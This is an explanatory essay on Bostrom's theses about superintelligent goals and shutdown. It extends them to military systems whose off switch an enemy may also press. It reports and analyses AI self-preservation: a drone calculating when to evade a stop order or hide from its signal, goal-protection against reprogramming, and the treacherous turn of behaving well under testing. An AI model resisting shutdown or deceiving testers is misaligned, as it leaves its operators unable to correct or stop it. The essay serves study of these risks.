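# Bostrom's arguments on superintelligent goals and the off switch an enemy also wants to press

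## Bostrom's theses and the parties to a contested off switch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended two claims about artificial agents in the paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and the book *Superintelligence* (2014). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, help with so many different goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Together, these claims suggest that a capable machine with a harmless-looking task could have a reason to keep people from switching it off.

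Bostrom wrote mainly about a machine and the people who build it. War adds an enemy who wants to switch the machine off. An army that fields an autonomous system has good reason to make it hard for the enemy to stop, but the same protections may make it harder for the army to stop too. How far Bostrom's two theses apply in that situation depends on exactly what he claimed.

### The paper and the book

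Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford when he wrote both works. The journal *Minds and Machines* published the paper in May 2012. It is a short conceptual argument that modestly aims to map the range of behaviour to expect from a superintelligent agent and to point out some dangers in building one. According to Wikipedia's *Superintelligence* entry, Oxford University Press published the book in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September.

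In the book, Bostrom uses the theses as steps in a longer argument. He adds the premise that the first superintelligence might get so far ahead of everyone else that nobody could oppose it. If its goal took no account of people, and it had instrumental reasons to gather resources and remove threats, human extinction would be a plausible default outcome. Much of the rest of the book deals with the "control problem" of how a superintelligence's builders could get it to serve their interests. Bostrom acknowledges in the preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong."

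According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog commentary from the month the book came out, Bostrom's case for orthogonality hardly changed between the two works. His wording on self-preservation changed slightly. In 2012 he wrote that "even agents" with no intrinsic concern for their own survival would, in a fairly wide range of conditions, come to care about it as a means. In 2014 he wrote "many agents", which leaves more room for the kind of exception sought by anyone who hopes to build a machine that accepts shutdown.

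### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom tentatively defines a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify, because it is good only at chess. The definition leaves open how anyone would build such a mind and whether it would be conscious.

Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means–ends reasoning in general". Finding the quickest way across a city takes the same skill whether the traveller is going to a wedding or a burglary, so on this definition the burglar's purpose doesn't make him less intelligent. Philosophers often use "rational" in a sense that does judge the purpose. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of someone whose ambition is to count every blade of grass on Earth. A philosopher might call that person irrational, while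 an economist would ask only whether the person's preferences are consistent and whether the actions follow from them. Bostrom sides with the economist and adds that the agent must be good at getting what it wants.

If intelligence included good judgement about what to want, a brilliant machine with a worthless goal would be close to a contradiction in terms, and the orthogonality thesis would fail. Bostrom replies that whether we call the machine intelligent matters little, because a machine that isn't fully rational in the philosopher's sense could still be superb at planning, and its influence over the world comes from planning.

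An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final goal. For someone who plays the piano for pleasure, playing is a final goal and paying the piano tuner is an instrumental one. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal that very different people share is filing a tax return, which keeps them out of trouble that would get in the way of almost anything else they wanted. For machines, he picks deliberately pointless final goals, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi. He thinks such goals would be easier to program than a concern for human flourishing.

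### Omohundro's chess robot

The idea that a machine would protect itself as a means to something else was not new in 2012. Bostrom credits two "pioneering" papers by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and says his own work has the same underlying idea. Omohundro put one of them, *The Basic AI Drives*, online in November 2007 and published it in the proceedings of the First AGI (artificial general intelligence) Conference in February 2008. The other is *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, according to the reference list in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* entry. Bostrom's paper dates both to 2008, while his book dates one of them to 2007.

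Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that an advanced AI system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. His list includes drives to improve itself, protect its goals from modification, protect itself and acquire resources. He gave the best-known illustration at a workshop in Memphis in March 2008, in a ten-minute talk that he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Another speaker, Ron Arkin, had just ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might rather hear about chess machines. Omohundro answered that even a chess robot could be harmful. Unless its makers designed it very carefully, it "will resist being turned off", because it can't play chess when it is off.

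Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower can sometimes hold back, and people file tax returns without feeling an urge to do so. He also says that his treatment differs from Omohundro's in more substantial ways, but he doesn't list them. Comparing the texts shows at least one difference, which is that Omohundro's argument relies on self-improvement. He expects almost every sufficiently powerful system to modify itself until it behaves like an ideal economic agent, one that scores every possible outcome with a number and acts to get the highest expected score. Bostrom's argument requires only that a system have a goal that lies in the future and enough intelligence to see that staying around would help to reach it. His conclusion is also weaker. He describes what is likely for many goals in many situations, while Omohundro writes in his abstract that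 drives appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design".

### The parts of an off switch

An off switch is any means by which people stop a system, such as a button, a command over a radio link, a cut in power, or the withdrawal of a service the system depends on. Each has four parts: someone who decides that the system should stop, a signal that carries the decision, a mechanism that acts on the signal by opening a circuit or ending a program, and the system itself, which may be able to interfere.

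In his account of the Flash Crash on the American financial markets, Bostrom describes a switch that worked. On 6 May 2010 automated trading programs passed stock-index futures back and forth while prices fell, and at the worst point a trillion dollars of value had disappeared. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic circuit breaker halted trading in the contract. Trading resumed five seconds later, and prices soon began to recover. The exchange had made the decision in advance by setting a rule about how far prices could move. The fall in prices was the signal, and the exchange's stop logic was the mechanism. The halt did not depend on the trading programs' cooperation. Bostrom stresses that the programs were not particularly intelligent, and he concludes that some events move too fast for human supervisors, so the stop has to be in place beforehand and work without their intervention.

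A drone is a harder case. Bostrom noted that human operators still controlled most American military drones remotely, while work to make the drones more autonomous was under way. The person who decides may be very far from the mechanism that carries out the order, and the signal has to cross a space where other people also have transmitters. More autonomy also changes the last of the four parts. The trading programs could not plan around the circuit breaker, but an aircraft that plans its own route can at least affect whether an order reaches it.

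### Operator, system and enemy

Bostrom sets out the control problem using the economists' idea of a principal–agent problem, which can arise when one party acts on another's behalf. He finds two in an AI project. The first is that the developers may not act in the sponsor's interest, which ordinary management can deal with through measures such as background checks and audits. The second is that the superintelligence may not act in the interest of the project building it, and he argues that this will require new techniques. In both problems, the only people who might want to stop the system are those who commissioned or built it.

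A contested off switch has three parties:

- The operator is the person or chain of command entitled to stop the system.
- The system is the machine, with whatever goal its designers gave it or its training produced.
- The enemy is a party outside the chain of command that gains if the system is stopped, misled or captured.

An off switch is contested when an enemy can press it, forge or block its stop order, or destroy it. Whether the enemy wants the system on or off depends on the situation. Before an air raid, it would want the defender's missile batteries shut down. But if one of those batteries had mistaken the defender's own aircraft for targets, the enemy would want the stop order to fail. The operator therefore risks both an unwanted shutdown and a failure to shut down when necessary.

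Operators respond to the first fear by hardening the system, making it more difficult for outsiders to stop or alter. They may require a secret code with every stop order, or let the machine continue its mission when the radio link goes silent. An operator who has lost the code or whose transmitter is jammed then cannot stop the machine either.

Omohundro's talk includes a figure something like the enemy. To explain why a machine would want to guard its goals, Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that a "malicious arsonist agent" talks into burning books. The arsonist targets the agent's goal, not an off switch. On Omohundro's account, the machine guards its goal because any change would be bad as judged by the goal it has now. That reason applies whether an arsonist or the owner proposes the change, and the same difficulty arises with the off switch.

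### Three reasons why a system keeps running

Suppose an operator orders a drone to break off its mission, and it flies on. The drone may be working as its engineers intended. They built it to ignore any stop order without a valid code, as a defence against forged orders, and the operator's code has expired. Or shrapnel may have cut the antenna cable, so the drone never received the order. Or the drone's planning software may have calculated that stopping would leave the mission unfinished, and steered the drone behind a ridge where the signal cannot reach it.

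These cases look the same to the operator on the ground, who sees only a drone that should have stopped and did not, but they need different remedies. A new code fixes the hardened drone, and a new cable fixes the damaged one. Neither would permanently fix the drone that hid behind the ridge, because as long as its goal favours staying on, it has a reason to look for another way to avoid the order. Its designers would have to change that goal or remove the drone's ability to act on it.

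Bostrom's argument is only about this last drone. "Shutdown resistance" is a useful name for any behaviour by which a system prevents or delays its own shutdown, but because the term covers every cause, an instance of it is weak evidence about the system's goals. An investigator would first have to send a valid order over a working link and see whether the machine still carried on. Even then, the cause could be a software fault. The evidence would be better if the behaviour disappeared when the machine had a goal that shutdown does not harm.

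These causes can combine. A machine with a reason to stay on could do so more easily if engineers had already told it to continue whenever the link drops, since it would only need to let the link drop. The reason could also be benign. Bostrom remarks in a parenthesis that an AI that really served people's interests might be making a mistake if it let them shut it down or build another AI that could turn out unfriendly. A loyal military system could reason similarly about an order to stand down during a battle, and it would be right if the enemy had forged the order.

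### War and rival states in *Superintelligence*

The book considers how competition to build superintelligence could lead to war. Bostrom expects governments to nationalise any project on their territory that seems close to superintelligence. A powerful state might also try to acquire foreign projects through espionage, bribery, kidnapping or conquest, and might destroy those it could not acquire. If two nations are racing, the one behind might launch a desperate strike, and the leader, foreseeing this, might strike first. A "surgical strike" on a rival's project could set off a wider conflict, and might not be feasible if the host country had taken precautions. In an endnote, Bostrom counts war between countries competing to build superintelligence as a possible existential risk in its own right.

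Military robots play a smaller role in Bostrom's arguments. He writes that a superintelligence highly skilled at hacking could hijack them, among other things. They also appear in his story about misplaced confidence, in which drones at first kill civilians by mistake but become more precise as they get smarter, and the public concludes that smarter AI is always safer.

In these passages, states that attack AI target a project, including its staff and computers. Bostrom does not discuss there an operator who has deployed a finished system and expects an enemy to try to switch it off. The two theses are his, as are the argument that many goals give a machine a reason to stay on and the prediction that states may attack each other's AI projects. The claim that hardening a system against an enemy can cause its operator to lose control of it is an addition to his argument, as is the application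 of that claim to drones and to the AI models of the 2020s.

Two of Bostrom's qualifications bear on that application. First, he says that the loose link between intelligence and goals, and the convergence of instrumental goals, "do not matter much" for weak agents, because they are easy to control and can do little damage. This assumes that nobody else is interfering with the controls. Second, he grants in both works that a superintelligence's instrumental reasons are more complicated when it cannot rule out the existence of other powerful superintelligences. The strategic considerations involved are not yet fully understood, he says, and may qualify his examples in important ways. A war with superintelligent systems on both sides would be such a case, and he left it open.

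## How most goals give a system a reason to stay on

Bostrom's 2012 paper discusses self-preservation in two paragraphs, which contain no mathematics and don't mention an off switch. Computer scientists have since tried to prove a similar claim, and several philosophers have replied that neither the passage nor the proofs show that a machine is likely to resist shutdown. Much of the disagreement is about what "most goals" means, and whether training produces goals in a way that makes counting them useful.

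### The wording of the two theses

In the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, so you can't infer a point's position on one from its position on the other. The thesis is about which agents are possible in principle, and Bostrom warns in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal may be hard in practice. He also allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that badly wanted to be stupid might soon stop being intelligent.

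Bostrom argues that even an extremely intelligent machine might not want to do what is morally right. The philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire would support this claim, but Bostrom says he doesn't need it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It could therefore understand exactly why its operator wants to stop it and still carry on.

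In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom calls some instrumental values convergent because attaining them would make success more likely for agents with many different final goals, in many different situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. The thesis therefore combines a claim about what would be useful to an agent with a prediction about what agents will do.

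Neither thesis gives a probability for any particular goal. Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers were competent, an observer can predict that it will pursue the goal they gave it. If they made it by copying a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives. An observer who knows almost nothing about its final goal can still use convergence. An army that buys a drone knows at least what it asked for, so it has more information than that observer, although it may not know what goal the drone's training produced.

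### From a goal to a reason to survive

Bostrom derives self-preservation in three steps:

1. An agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. In many scenarios, if the agent is still around later, it can do things that make the goal more likely to be achieved.
3. So the agent has an instrumental reason to try to be around later.

The fourth step is that pressing the off switch would prevent the agent from being around later, so the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown. Bostrom says only that agents would care about survival "to some degree", so other considerations could outweigh it.

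The argument fails if the goal concerns only the present moment, or if the agent could do nothing useful by staying around. Bostrom argues that it can still apply to a goal with a clear end point. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check that there were 32 and that each met the specification, and then check again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would keep going if checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. Similarly, a drone sent to photograph one bridge might have a reason to stay in the air and photograph it again. Limited fuel would normally end this, as would a deadline written into the goal.

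### Keeping a goal and keeping a body

Bostrom's term "goal-content integrity" means keeping one's final goals unchanged. An agent is more likely to work toward its present goals in the future if it still has them, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing them. This applies only to final goals, and an intelligent agent will often drop one instrumental goal for another as it learns more.

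Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is in a sense more fundamental than survival. He says this seems odd to us because survival is usually one of our final goals. But a program can move to another computer or copy itself exactly, so losing one machine may matter very little to its goal. He suggests that it might make more sense to distinguish such programs by their final values than by their bodies or memories. He calls the units defined this way "teleological threads", and a thread survives as long as something is still pursuing its goal.

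An enemy who captures and reprograms a system threatens its goal at least as much as one who shoots it down. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, illustrates this with a machine whose goal is as many paperclips as possible. If someone changes the goal to as few as possible, the world will probably end up with fewer paperclips. Similarly, a destroyed drone only stops serving its mission, while a captured one can work against it. The goal could therefore favour shutdown, since a drone about to be captured might serve its mission best by wiping its own memory.

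As with Omohundro's book-loving agent, the same reason applies to changes the owner makes, such as giving a drone a new mission. Designers could avoid this problem by making the final goal something like "carry out the operator's current orders", so that a new mission would change only an instrumental goal, though they would still have to get that final goal into the machine.

Bostrom describes several situations in which an agent might change its own final goals. If others refuse to deal with an agent because they do not trust it to keep its commitments, it could make keeping them a final goal and let others verify the change. An agent might also drop part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision. The first case is relevant to off switches, because a machine whose owners would deploy it only if it accepted shutdown could have an instrumental reason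 to become one that does.

### What resistance is worth

Bostrom doesn't put numbers on any of this, but some invented ones show when the reason to resist is strong enough to act on. Suppose a drone's goal is to finish mapping a minefield. It will succeed with a chance of 0.9 if it stays on. If it stops, the chance that the map gets finished is 0.2. The drone can try to dodge the stop order, which works with a chance of 0.6 and costs 0.1 in fuel and risk, measured on the same scale. Resisting is then worth

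0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.52

while accepting the order is worth 0.2. If the map is all that matters to the drone, it should resist.

Now suppose a replacement is ready and has a 0.88 chance of finishing the map. Resisting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.88 − 0.1, or about 0.79, and accepting is worth 0.88. The drone has the same goal and the same ability to resist as before, but it no longer has a good enough reason to resist.

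| Case | Value of accepting the stop | Value of resisting |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement, resisting works with chance 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Replacement succeeds with chance 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| No replacement, resisting works with chance 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

In general, a system has reason to resist when the chance that resisting works, multiplied by the difference that staying on makes to the goal, is greater than what resisting takes away from the goal. With the other figures unchanged, a replacement with a chance of success above about 0.73 removes that reason. Weakness can also remove it, as the last row shows. A drone that is unlikely to dodge the order does better to obey it, but this reason for obeying will disappear if the drone becomes more capable.

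Suppose an enemy can also send stop orders, and that the operator's orders come with the good replacement while the enemy's come with no replacement. If the drone can't tell who sent an order, resisting becomes the better choice once it estimates the chance of an enemy sender at more than about 22 per cent. Even though the drone has exactly the same goals as its operator, it would disobey some genuine orders because it can't rule out that they are forged.

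### Copies, rivals and surprises

A copy running elsewhere with the same goal is the ideal replacement for a system that is shut down, which is why Bostrom says that preserving one particular body "need not be" important to a software agent. Such an agent may therefore have less reason to resist a shutdown that stops only one copy. But if the operator loses confidence in the software and stops every copy at once, no replacement with the same goal remains. The system's reason to resist would then be strongest when the operator most needs it to stop.

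Rivals can also affect whether a system has reason to resist shutdown. Bostrom notes that agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to acquire resources, and that a late starter may find nothing left to take. Resisting shutdown might similarly provoke a strong rival into a response worse than shutdown. But strong rivals could also make survival more valuable, if the goal would be lost without the system to defend it.

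Bostrom also writes that an agent that has convergent reasons and recognises them may think of ways to act on them that don't readily occur to us. We could predict that a superintelligence would protect its ability to reach its goal, but not the particular steps it would take. An engineer who has blocked every method of evading shutdown they can think of may still not know how many are left.

### Counting the end states

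*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to express convergence mathematically. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). The model has a set of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule that chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible.

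Turner and colleagues take a set of rewards, shuffle them among the states in every possible way, and count how often a given action is best. They don't assume that the agent has any particular reward function.

Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of four states: shutdown, A, B or C. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these states, one to each, in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 4 in six of them. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will go to the state with the highest reward, so it avoids shutdown in the other 18 cases, or three-quarters. With nine alternatives to shutdown instead of three, the share would be nine-tenths.

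In this count, shutdown is no worse than any other single state, and the agent is equally unlikely to settle in state A. But an agent can usually leave A, whereas nothing follows permanent shutdown, so an agent heading anywhere else has to avoid shutdown altogether. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to a pause after which the operator restarts the system with its goal intact.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the idea with Pac-Man. If a ghost is just to the player's left, going left leads to the "game over" screen, while going elsewhere keeps thousands of possible long-run outcomes open. Most ways of assigning rewards to those outcomes favour staying alive, even though most of these reward schemes look nothing like the game's real score.

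The proofs apply to optimal agents in finite environments they can fully observe. Real systems are rarely optimal and rarely see everything, and Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that superintelligent machines will seek power. They also show that keeping more options open isn't always optimal. In one small environment from their appendix, the action that gives more power is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because for the others it is a detour.

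*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. It requires only a "retargetable" decision process, roughly one whose choices can be redirected by changing its settings. If more settings steer the process towards staying on than towards shutdown, then most settings produce a system that stays on. This result covers a much wider class of systems, but it still only counts possible settings, and engineers don't choose settings at random.

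### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for the effects of training. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. In the video game CoinRun, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour fitted the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar call the set of all goals that fit an agent's training its "training-compatible goal set".

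They then place the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or do something else but can't return to any state it saw in training. Rewards for the new states didn't affect its behaviour in training, so swapping those rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well.

Suppose that one such goal gives a reward of 5 for shutdown, which the agent can collect only once, and 3 for a state that it can keep returning to. If future rewards count for less than present ones, the repeated visits might be worth as much as 1.5 visits now. Staying on is then worth 4.5, so the goal favours shutdown. If the two rewards are swapped, staying on is worth 7.5 and shutdown is worth 3. Each state that the agent can revisit often enough allows a similar swap, which turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. If there are *n* such states, at least *n* out of every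 *n* + 1 goals favour avoiding shutdown. With three states, that is again three-quarters.

This brings the argument closer to a real trained system, but it depends heavily on assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list. They assume that the agent learns a goal and gives enough weight to the future. They also assume that no reward is ever negative, so carrying on never makes things worse, and that the new situation shares no reachable states with training. Finally, they assume that training picks at random from the compatible goals, with each equally likely. Without that last assumption, showing that most goals favor staying on doesn't show that this agent's goal probably does. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged a similar gap in a footnote, saying that designers may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others.

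### What an agent with random desires would do

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts random goals for the sake of argument and finds that much of Bostrom's list still doesn't follow. Gallow first argues that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because trying takes too much time and will probably fail. Bostrom goes from saying that survival is useful to predicting that agents will pursue it, and Gallow says this inference isn't valid. In the table above, for example, the drone with a 0.1 chance of success would be better off staying on, but it shouldn't resist shutdown.

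Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, including desires about her own choices as well as their results. If she has only one decision to make, between two acts such as accepting or resisting shutdown, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other.

When there are later choices, random desires favour acts that leave more of them open, all else being equal. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes and each is equally likely to be the one she likes best, she will take the first only one time in five. Gallow and Turner's group agree on this bias, and the arithmetic is the same as in the count of end states.

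A system can favor having more choices without protecting its own life. Gallow has Sia choose between a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, random desires can make her much more likely to play than to take the safe option. This is a good counterexample to self-preservation, but it wouldn't reassure the drone's operator, because the Sia who plays roulette is indifferent to danger and still passes up the option that would end her choices.

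Gallow does find support for goal-content integrity. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or accept new desires that will make her choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever of two outcomes she prefers. If she changes them, she gets a third outcome, with no later choice. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that the better of the first two is also better than the third. Gallow infers that Sia may be unlikely to let people shut her down to change her desires. An operator who stops a system to reprogram it may therefore face more resistance than one who only turns it off for the night.

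Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality alone doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. In their view, an agent that abandons a goal no longer needs the means to it, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic replied that we will probably build AIs that judge the whole future by their present values, since people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for a very useful AI that isn't. If the critic is right, the paper's conclusion could be true of rationality in general and still give little comfort about the machines that companies build.

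Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis against Gallow and against a 2024 paper by the philosopher David Thorstad. Using decision trees and assuming nothing about the agent's goals, Tarsney shows that several formal versions of power are convergent instrumental goals, and treats survival as a form of power. But Tarsney also finds that we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For example, a ship is more useful than a laboratory for some goals and less useful for others. In such cases, we can't use the convergence thesis to predict the agent's choice.

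Tarsney thinks the prediction works better for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, so the argument applies less well to a drone. If staying on had no downside, it would usually be the better option, because a running system can often still switch itself off later. When resisting shutdown risks damage or a lost mission, the options are harder to rank, and the details of the goal and the situation matter more than instrumental convergence does.

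### Other goals, and what a stop order reveals

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. Bostrom seems to mean that the action makes success more likely, and Sharadin asks what it should be compared with. The natural answer is doing nothing, but sometimes that is the best way to get what you want, as for a job applicant who will get the post unless he pesters the department. Sharadin proposes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action, and he argues that Bostrom's case for dangerous convergence fails on both this account and its main competitor.

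Sharadin's main example is an agent that acquires extreme amounts of resources, and it isn't obvious what to compare that with. The comparison is clearer for shutdown, because the operator's order sets obeying against resisting. In the first row of the table, resisting promotes the drone's goal compared with obeying, but it might not compared with a third option, such as briefing a replacement and then stopping. Designers can therefore weaken the reason to resist by giving the machine a better way to hand over its work. Sharadin also thinks that even if convergent reasons exist, they are probably very weak.

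One of Thorstad's main points in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is that a weak reason may not decide what an agent does if the agent has other reasons. An advanced system may have many final goals, including respect for what people want, and survival could help with one of them and conflict with another. To conclude that an agent will resist shutdown because survival helps one of its goals, Bostrom's defenders would need to say which goals the agent has and how it weighs them.

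For the minefield drone, resisting was worth 0.52 and obeying 0.2. If the drone also cares about obeying orders, and gives disobedience a penalty of more than 0.32 on the same scale, it will stop. Thorstad is right that Bostrom's premises don't rule this out, but they don't guarantee it either. If the mission and everything else except the drone's concern for orders became ten times as important to it, the penalty would have to be more than 3.2. A designer who relies on a competing goal has to know that it will still be strong enough when the stakes are highest.

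Thorstad also argues that a person's request to shut down is evidence that carrying on will lead to something bad, so a machine that cares about the outcome may prefer to stop. This is an objection to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence a shutdown button. Thorstad compares the machine to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

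The argument works best when the request to shut down clearly comes from someone who means well, but in war it may come from the enemy. A forged order to stop is evidence that the enemy wants the machine off, which is normally a reason for it to keep running. Thorstad's solution therefore depends on being able to verify who sent the order, and so does the loyal drone in the earlier calculation.

Another of Thorstad's objections matters less for autonomous weapons. Thorstad points out that an existential catastrophe would badly set back many final goals, so a machine with such goals would have a reason to stop before causing one. But a weapon that keeps attacking after a ceasefire can cause a disaster without threatening humanity, and most of its possible goals need not be set back at all.

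### Whether training carries over to new situations

The dispute over random goals continued in 2026, when Thorstad challenged an assumption used in Krakovna and Kramar's proof, that every training-compatible goal is equally likely. If you come across an unattended pet albino snake, you could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. Even if you have never been in this situation before, the number of other options doesn't make you less likely to walk away, because you already know that stealing is wrong. Thorstad says that leading AI systems also learn general features of situations. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one, and a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour them in new situations.

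This is a strong objection to treating *n*/(*n* + 1) as a forecast. Training favours some compatible goals over others, and nobody has shown that it favours the ones that resist shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar had themselves called for work on how likely their assumptions are to hold. Their proof still establishes the narrower point that good behaviour in training is compatible with many goals that would lead a system to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

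One reply is that training might teach the wrong general lesson. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a capable system with misaligned goals would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise misbehaviour. It would earn high rewards, which would strengthen the goals behind its behaviour. Bostrom had described a similar danger in 2012, in which a machine cooperates until cooperation no longer serves its goal. If this happened, good conduct in training and in similar situations would be poor evidence about conduct in a different one. But the argument assumes that the system already has misaligned goals, which is part of what Thorstad wants to see demonstrated.

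Training could also make survival a final goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied systems that learn what people want from the choices they make. People often choose things for what they lead to, as when someone eats vegetables to stay healthy. A common learning method doesn't distinguish this from liking vegetables. In a model with three states, an agent trained this way stays at the means forever instead of going on to the end. The paper doesn't apply this result to off switches, but the same mistake is possible there. If trainers consistently prefer drones that stay in the air, because a drone on the ground can't do its job, the system may learn to value staying in the air. It would then have a reason to resist being switched off even if a replacement could do its job.

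Carlsmith (2022) takes a position between the two sides in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith expects that, by default, systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives will have incentives to seek power. But it may not be very hard to train this out of them if people try. Humans evolved a desire for power when no one was trying to prevent it.

Thorstad accepts a more modest worry, that current training may give systems too little experience of shutdown requests, and agrees that adding more would be sensible. A military system would have to train on forged orders as well as real ones, so that it learned to obey its operator and refuse the enemy. That training would also give it practice at refusing to stop.

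## Bostrom's control methods when an enemy is present

Bostrom's TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015) gives two reasons to doubt that people could simply switch the machine off, a common reply to worries about shutdown resistance. First, people may have come to depend on the system. Bostrom asks, "where is the off switch to the Internet?" Second, an intelligent opponent can see the attempt coming. Chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reasons to switch humanity off, but they didn't because humans anticipate threats and plan around them. A superintelligence would be much better at this than humans.

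Dependence is a bigger problem in war. A company that stops its scheduling software for a day loses roughly a day's business, but an army that stops the system running its air defences may lose whatever the system was protecting, because an enemy who learns of the shutdown can attack at that moment. Commanders may therefore tolerate odd behaviour that they would never accept in peacetime.

*Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes a review by the science writer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had neglected manual ways to pull the plug, such as shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. That might work for a machine in a data centre, though it would also cut off everyone else on the same grid. But enemies attack power stations, so an army has good reason to give an important system its own generators. The army could then no longer turn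 the system off by shutting down the power station.

### Chimpanzees and builders

The comparison with chimpanzees leaves out that chimpanzees did not design humans and never had a switch to turn them off. Bostrom acknowledges this difference in the preface to his book: "We do have one advantage: we get to build the stuff." He adds that people will probably get only one chance to use this advantage, since an unfriendly superintelligence would stop them from replacing it. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a clever opponent could defeat an improvised attempt to stop it, but it is no evidence that people couldn't build a reliable switch beforehand.

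The computer scientist Ernest Davis also questions whether greater intelligence brings greater power. *Superintelligence 8*, another of the reading group's posts, reports his objection that Bostrom credits humanity's power to a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity but ignores a much larger increase that came before it. If the larger increase brought no comparable gain in power, a machine's extra intelligence might not either.

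The writer Kevin Kelly, whom *Superintelligence 13* also quotes, expects engineers to reprogram any AI whose decisions they dislike. He thinks they are very unlikely to build one that nobody could alter, and says that doing so wouldn't help even a bad actor. But an army wants a machine that outsiders can't alter. The army can still correct such a machine itself only if the machine's locks reliably distinguish the owner from everyone else.

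In a war, the enemy is closer to the chimpanzees' position than the operator is. The enemy didn't build the system, doesn't hold the off switch, and faces intelligent people who expect an attempt to stop the system. Bostrom's point about intelligent opponents therefore applies even to a fairly stupid weapon, because its owners anticipate what the enemy will try.

### The enemy and the two agency problems

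Of Bostrom's two agency problems, the one between a sponsor and its developers arises mainly during development, and the one between a project and its AI arises mainly once the system is operating. An enemy adds a third problem, which can arise at either time. It is not an agent in either relationship, but it can exploit either one, by recruiting a developer or by misleading the system about what its operator wants. Remedies for one problem can also make another worse. Auditors can catch disloyal developers, but each auditor with access to the system is another person an enemy might recruit. If the project cuts auditors to keep its secrets, fewer people can notice that the AI is misbehaving. A wartime project will usually believe it is in a close race, and Bostrom warns that a project in such a race may skimp on safeguards because they slow it down.

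A political scientist who commented on *Superintelligence 13* objected to how often the other participants wrote "we". Even within one country, security agencies compete for money and keep secrets from one another, and some will be more careful than others. Similarly, several bodies may operate a military system together and disagree about when to stop it.

### Good behaviour while weak

An army would normally test a system before using it. Bostrom argues that tests of a superintelligence could fail because of what he calls the treacherous turn. While an AI is weak, it cooperates, and it gets better at cooperating as it gets smarter. Once it is too strong to stop, it begins to pursue its real goal without warning. An AI with bad goals has as much reason as a good one to want release, so both behave well during the test.

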